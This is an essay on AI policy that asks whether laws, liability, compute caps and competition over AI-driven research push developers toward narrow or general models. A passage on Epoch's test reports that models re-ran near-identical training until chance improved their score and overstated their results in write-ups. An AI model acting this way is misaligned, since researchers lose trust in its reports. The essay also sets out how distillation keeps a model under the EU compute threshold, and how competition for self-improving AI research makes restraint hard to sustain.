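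For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, training compute is again roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A model with half the parameters takes 6 × 10²⁴, well below it. The developer could train this smaller model on up to 16.7 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, and it would still be general.

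Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a 20-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts both but not the 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model, so the small model's total is about 5.2 × 10²⁴, roughly half the threshold.

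The threshold is also inexact. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than those, but it can't use its safeguards as an argument.

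### Have developers changed models to avoid a threshold?

It is unclear whether any developer has shrunk a model for this reason. Few companies publish their training compute, and none would gain much by admitting it. DeepSeek's V3 shows that a strong model can fall below the compute threshold. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 roughly matched in performance, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. But a shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's design better than European law does.

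Companies have designed other products to avoid crossing regulatory thresholds. Nvidia slowed the connections between its H800 chips to satisfy American export controls. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give an example from farming in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. EU law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and may have been at least as risky.

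Frontier developers have less reason to avoid the EU's threshold because they train with far more computation than it specifies. Based on one of the Commission's worked examples, 10²⁵ operations would take about 5.7 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $11 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer at that level would have to cut its training computation fiftyfold to get under the threshold.

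Complying is much cheaper than that. If a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue hired 100 people at $400,000 each to do the work, it would spend $40 million, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Refusing to comply would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), which for this developer would be $1.5 billion. The Commission has had the power to impose such fines since 2 August 2026. The threshold therefore gives frontier developers a reason to do more safety testing, but hardly any reason to build a different kind of model. It may matter more to a smaller company whose next model would only just cross it.

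### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework on how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

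New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law also applies above $500 million in revenue and requires a published framework, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

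SB 53 technically exempts narrow models, because it covers only models that are trained on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. But hardly anybody would train a narrow model with enough computation to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations anyway. The revenue test doesn't favour narrow models either, because it separates companies by size, regardless of how general their models are or how cautious the companies are.

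These laws mostly require disclosure. That could still improve reliability, as energy labels helped buyers choose efficient air conditioners. However, California plans to publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, which won't help a customer compare two models.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order aimed to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state regulation of AI (DWT, 2025). In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

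### Early access and export controls

The federal government has intervened more directly. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that three agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The arrangement is officially voluntary, and Tech Policy Press notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

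The government acted without waiting for the tests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026).

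In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. He notes that the government has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". The James Madison Institute worries that a president who can hold back a company's main product could demand political favours in return for approval.

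Congress could reduce both problems by setting the criteria in a statute. It might eventually have to, since Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without one. Export controls already have a legal basis, which may be why the government used them.

The federal system doesn't favour narrow models. A general model that is bad at hacking would pass, while a specialised model that finds security holes for defenders might need approval. A developer could try to remove the dangerous skill, but finding a security hole requires much of the same knowledge as fixing one, so the model might also get worse at programming. The tests are classified, which also makes it hard to design a model that stays just below the threshold.

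Delay is probably the more important cost, since a developer can charge extra for a new model only until a rival catches up. The prospect of delay makes cheaper models below the threshold somewhat more attractive, but those are general too. The developer can also shorten the delay by giving the government access while finishing its own testing.

### A preference for narrow tools in public services

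Governments also buy AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) proposes a rule for British police forces called technological parsimony. Under this rule, a force should choose a narrow tool if one can solve the problem and the force has the data and expertise to build it. If the force chooses a general model instead, it should record why the narrow option was not viable.

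They argue that building a narrow tool requires people to do much of the safety work. To train a system that matches faces, engineers have to define a correct match and collect labelled examples. They can then measure how often the system fails for different groups of people. But a police force can get a general model to summarise witness statements with a single prompt, without measuring anything. An officer who wants to check the summary properly has to read the whole statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

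This argument is strongest for open-ended writing. If a general model only has to extract the date from a statement, a force can test it on 1,000 labelled statements, just as it would test a narrow tool. Relins and Birks would still treat the system as general, because they classify a product by the model inside it rather than its task. They also recommend that forces stop using general models in operations until researchers develop suitable tests.

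Their definition would stop a company from putting a general model behind a form with one button and calling it narrow. But it would also exclude most of the specialised language models that make commercial sense, because companies usually make them by adapting general ones. The rule would mainly help tools for jobs like matching faces or transcribing interviews. Relins and Birks accept that there will often be no viable narrow tool.

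A police force is too small a customer to change what frontier developers build. If public bodies across a continent adopted the same rule, they could create a dependable market for narrow tools, and more companies would have reason to improve them. Frontier developers would probably keep building general models for everyone else.

### A proposal to restrict generality itself

The most detailed proposal to penalise generality comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; expanded 2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine generality, autonomy (carrying out long tasks with little human supervision) and intelligence (matching human experts). He would steer developers towards "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these traits.

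Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out five tiers. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
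| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus an off switch nobody can remove and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so both belong in RT-1. The best AI agents of 2026 can work for hours on many kinds of tasks, often at expert level, and would probably fall into RT-3.

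Developers of systems strong in all three traits would also face strict liability. Executives and board members could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or by proving that it was safe.

Suppose a company thinks its agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, and that victims could prove negligence in a quarter of such cases. Strict liability would cost it $200 million a year on average, and ordinary liability $50 million. If only general systems face strict liability, giving up generality would save the company $150 million a year. If generality earns it $5 billion a year, the company will stay general and accept the risk. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, giving up generality would save $6 billion a year, and the company would do better to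 build something narrower.

The incentive therefore depends on how dangerous the company believes its own system is, so companies that underestimate the danger would respond least. A company worth less than $20 billion also couldn't pay the full damages, which is one reason to make executives personally liable.

A developer could also keep generality and give up autonomy, for example by selling a system that answers questions on any subject but can't act on its own. Aguirre would accept that, since his aim is to keep all three traits from being combined in one system. The proposal is less certain to make AI narrower, because developers would give up whichever trait earned them the least.

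The compute caps are simpler. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running an AI system. 100,000 H100 chips would reach the training limit in about eight months at half their maximum speed, and the running limit at about full speed. Unlike the EU, he would count the compute used to train a larger model towards the total for any smaller model distilled from it, so developers could not use distillation to avoid the cap.

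When he published these numbers in March 2025, no known model had reached 10²⁷. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's estimated level, the largest training run passed the cap around the end of 2025. Adopting the cap now might therefore mean withdrawing models that people already use.

### Can a law define generality?

Aguirre lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and dozens of video games, as an example of strong generality. But the European Commission says a model trained to play chess or video games is not general-purpose. If two serious attempts at a definition classify game-playing programs differently, courts would have trouble classifying an AI agent that handles a company's tax, payroll and contracts.

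Wang and colleagues think the problem is more than wording. A model that writes children's stories and legal documents raises different concerns in each use, and no property of the model itself captures both. Lawmakers who regulate the model anyway tend to rely on what they can measure, such as training compute, which is a poor measure of either danger. A compute threshold may miss a system that spreads misinformation but was trained with little compute, and may cover a harmless climate model. Wang and colleagues would usually regulate uses and consequences instead. Aviation regulators are proposing a similar change, replacing the ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit on noise.

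A developer could also divide a general system into fifty narrow ones and add a program that sends each request to the right one. Each part might qualify as narrow, but the customer would notice no difference. A regulator could judge the combined system instead. Relins and Birks propose a similar rule, which treats a whole chain as general if any model in it is general, but this rule wouldn't apply to a system whose fifty parts were all truly narrow.

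A law can be workable even if its terms are vague. Courts have long applied standards such as "reasonable care". Aguirre would make the developer prove that its system is narrow, and a regulator could test the claim, for example by asking a model sold for tax returns to write a computer virus or plan a holiday. Many adapted language models would fail that test because they keep much of the original model's range of abilities.

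Wang and colleagues allow technical limits when three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe and plausible and comes from the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They accept that catastrophic risks from general models may justify such limits. Whether a cap makes sense therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and better definitions would not settle that.

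### Could governments enforce a cap?

Inspectors can't easily see what a data centre is training, so Aguirre would rely on the chips themselves, which only a few companies can make. A chip could report its location and how much it had computed, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that auditors can check.

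Better training methods are a harder problem. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch estimates, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁶ in about 27 months. Regulators would have to cut the cap tenfold every 27 months to hold capability steady, and each cut would bring more companies and smaller groups of chips under the rules. Aguirre concedes this and would let an international agency lower the cap. He also accepts that computing might eventually become a poor guide to capability, in which case regulators would have to test models directly.

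Enforcing a cap would take staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing and budget too small to enforce the current rules, and recommended at least 160 people for general models by 2030. A cap would also need more than one government, because developers could otherwise train their models elsewhere. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would have to agree.

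### What would people lose?

A strict limit on general models could prevent further discoveries like those AI has already made in mathematics, including ones nobody can predict.

Aguirre replies that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want. AlphaFold and the new weather models support his claim, since both are narrow and extremely useful. A cap would also leave most existing general models in place, so companies could keep distilling them, though future improvements would be lost.

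Aguirre's Keep the Future Human is less convincing when it predicts that a cap on computing would lead companies to make smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. Smaller systems would likely get better, but when chip shortages limited Chinese developers, they made general models cheaper instead of making specialised ones. Companies under a cap would probably do the same. Aguirre's tiers and liability rules are more likely to produce specialisation, because they would make a narrow system cheaper to sell than a general one of the same size.

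The international agency could raise the caps once developers could prove that larger systems were safe, so some of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. Delay can still do serious harm. If a general model would have found a cancer treatment in 2031 and narrow tools took until 2035, many people would die in those four years. Aguirre's case depends on the risk of catastrophe being large enough to outweigh such losses.

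## Do rivalry and AI-driven research prevent developers from changing course?

A capable AI model can help build its successor by writing training code, running experiments and looking for faults in the data. Its developer therefore gains from a better model even if no customer uses it. A faster airliner does not help design the next one, so Concorde was worth nothing to its makers unless airlines bought it.

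Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research, and a new model makes that research 10 per cent more productive. The extra research is worth $2 billion a year. If the model cost $4 billion to develop and a better one replaces it after six months, internal use alone recovers a quarter of that cost. Customers still have to pay for the rest, but they have less power to make the developer change course. Courts and insurers also have less influence over a model that never leaves the company.

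### When does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no more researchers or chips than before. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a model that helps with code to one that builds its successor alone, so the economists call this narrower possibility self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs when:

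ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. By 2026, better methods had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. Ȧ is how much efficiency improves each year, and C is the capability of the models. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity in the brackets when the second rises by 1 per cent.

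The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other two describe the loop through AI, in which better methods produce better models, which then find better methods.

Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, a growth rate of 10 per cent. Once efficiency reaches 200, they have to add more than 20 a year for the growth rate to rise. If the left side of the formula equals 0.5, they add only 14, and growth falls to 7 per cent. If it equals 1.2, they add 23, and growth rises to 11.5 per cent.

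Cunningham and his colleagues made a rough estimate of how close AI is to a self-sustaining loop, in which better models speed up the research that improves them. They assume that doubling research effort roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency, because the two have grown at similar rates. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's capability index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort again, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 per cent.

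The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

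Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even the fourfold figure, if it means AI helps as much as everyone working four times as fast. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, growth averaged 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold and came in the same eight points, growth averaged 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

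### Could the race favour a narrow skill?

The same paper distinguishes the narrow capability that speeds up AI research from the broad capability that affects the rest of the economy. Its condition for acceleration includes only the narrow kind. A model that was excellent at improving training code, but no better than its predecessor at summarising a witness statement, could therefore sustain the feedback loop.

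Competition to do AI research faster could push developers away from generality. A company that cared most about speeding up its own research might concentrate its training on programming and experiments, and neglect law, medicine and translation. Rivalry would then produce a specialised system that few customers had asked for.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI now scores its models on an internal index of self-improvement, which includes tasks such as debugging research systems and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on this index. The index gives OpenAI a second headline measure that is narrower than Epoch's.

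Progress has also been uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update to its tests of skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

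This unevenness doesn't prove that developers have chosen a narrower goal, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, whatever the developer's goal. Customers also pay most for programming, so for now a company can use much the same training to pursue both research skill and revenue.

A narrow research skill may also stop producing further gains. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two steps. Even if AI makes one step free, the run still costs $50 million, and further savings depend on the other step. If that step requires judgement about which ideas are worth trying, the developer needs a broader model. Cunningham and his colleagues expect progress to come in temporary spurts because of such limits.

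The supply of chips could be another limit, because many past discoveries helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling both raises capability to 400, but doubling A alone leaves it at 100. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

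A developer that built a specialised research system would probably return to general models later. The system might produce a method for training models on far fewer examples, which would improve general models too. The developer would also need money for more chips, and the obvious source is customers with many kinds of work.

### How much AI research can AI do?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access.

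On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, mostly by reusing older methods. But its version also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results, so a human researcher would have had to check everything.

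The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both models still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was also a problem.

The test may be a little unfair to AI because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and many human research projects fail. It also covers only one method. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

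AI helps substantially with engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Cunningham and his colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the code each of its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is about 1.8 times faster. This assumes the extra code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful.

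OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training the smaller Luna model after receiving fairly vague instructions. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

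The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

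These numbers are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help competitors. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed, however, that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

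Forecasters disagree about whether AI R&D will keep accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that extending the trend puts full automation less than a year away. But in an earlier METR test, which Cunningham and his colleagues cite, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model soon ran out of ideas. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. Agents were cheaper at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending.

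The results suggest that AI helps AI researchers a great deal but cannot yet replace them. That help alone gives developers a reason to want more capable models for their own use. A company that switched to building cheap models for simple tasks would lose some of that help while its rivals kept it.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose two developers would both prefer a calmer market in which they competed on reliability. The table shows invented figures for one developer's yearly profit, in billions of dollars. Its rival faces the same choice.

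| | Rival changes course | Rival keeps pursuing generality |
|---|---|---|
| Developer changes course | 8 | 2 |
| Developer keeps pursuing generality | 10 | 5 |

Suppose a developer and its rival each decide whether to change course. If the rival changes, the developer earns 10 by carrying on and 8 by changing too. If the rival carries on, the developer earns 5 by carrying on and 2 by changing alone. The developer earns more by carrying on in both cases, and so does its rival. They therefore both carry on and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had changed. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

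Companies can sometimes escape the race because they meet the same rivals every year. For example, if a developer breaks an agreement to stop racing, it earns 10 in the first year, but its rival then resumes the race and both earn 5 in the second. The developer earns 15 over the two years, compared with 16 if it had kept the agreement. The threat of a renewed race works only if the rival can catch up. If a year's lead lets the developer's AI improve itself so quickly that nobody catches up, the developer keeps earning 10 a year, which is more than it would earn by keeping the agreement.

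AI-driven research therefore makes capability more valuable and agreements harder to keep. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the research process because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage. Believing this is enough to affect their choices, even if it is wrong.

An outside penalty could change the answer. If a government imposed a fine of $4 billion a year on any developer that kept pursuing general capability, the bottom row of the table would fall to 6 and 1, and a developer would earn more by changing course whatever its rival did. Rivalry makes a developer unlikely to redirect its work alone while general capability earns this much, but redirection is still possible.

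Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants AI to advance more slowly but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

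Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks American developers should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China they are serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If six more months are enough, the United States could slow down on its own and perhaps stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, which is longer than any lead the country has.

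### Have people given up tempting technologies before?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than people think. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The United States also dropped its plans for nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost and the risk of an accident.

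People sometimes hold back from a technology even when no law bans it. According to Maas, inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember existing weapons more easily than abandoned ones, and tend to assume that the abandoned projects they do remember could never have worked. This is reasonable, but a list of abandoned projects can't show how often restraint succeeds, since nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people built. In several of his cases, the technology was also expensive or had doubtful prospects.

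In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, redirected its funding away from general AI. It ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions. This needed no agreement because one agency controlled the budget, but it did not stop other people from pursuing general AI later with other money.

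One objection is that AI now promises much larger returns than most of these technologies did. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, whereas no one made money from death dust. Maas largely accepts this. He notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He found these conditions absent or weaker for AI in 2022.

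Public dislike has grown since, as the votes against data centres show. The other two conditions have, if anything, become less favourable. Each new model earns money within weeks, and companies in at least two countries can build good ones.

### What developers have done so far

In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and argued that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

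*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what people intend) and to protect its weights from theft. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It would be half the lead of a company three months ahead.

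The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones them by a median of two or three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay covers one pretraining run, and Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can still look for better methods and use whatever they find when the run begins.

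Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law that would set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates suggest that waiting periods could do more than the delay:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
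|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop and applies again with each new model. The estimates assume that developers observe it throughout the period of fastest progress, and the longer wait would have to cover even small improvements. Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment.

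Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, as Häggström supposes, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks.

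Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its restraint. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the company's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have decided that the delay hardly mattered.

The other commitments are mostly about safety. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

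Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability and autonomy. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version from 2027.

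The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement in November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Under way | Timing, to allow work on safety |
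| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promised as an experiment | Timing |
| White House accord | Signed, with deadlines approaching | Safety |
| Microsoft's code | Draft | Safety |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Safety |

None of these steps limits how general a model may be. Microsoft's code might make its models less autonomous, but they could still do just as many kinds of tasks. The closest thing to redirection may be a staffing change. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that lasts, it will change what some of the company's researchers are trying to improve, even though the models stay general.

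### Would an agreement be legal?

A developer can delay its own work without breaking competition law, but agreeing with rivals to delay is riskier. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule.

The US and the EU have both applied antitrust rules to agreements about technology. In 1969 the US government sued the country's main carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement between AI developers to limit general capability would also be an agreement not to improve a product.

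AI developers could reply that they would be withholding something dangerous, while those companies withheld something that protected the public. That argument might not be enough in an American court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that public safety justified their ban on competitive bidding.

Shared safety tests and security standards are probably easier to defend under antitrust law, because companies can adopt them and still compete on capability. Developers who want to limit generality itself would be wise to get an antitrust exemption before making an agreement, or to ask the government to impose the limit by law. A legal limit would also bind any rival that refused to sign.
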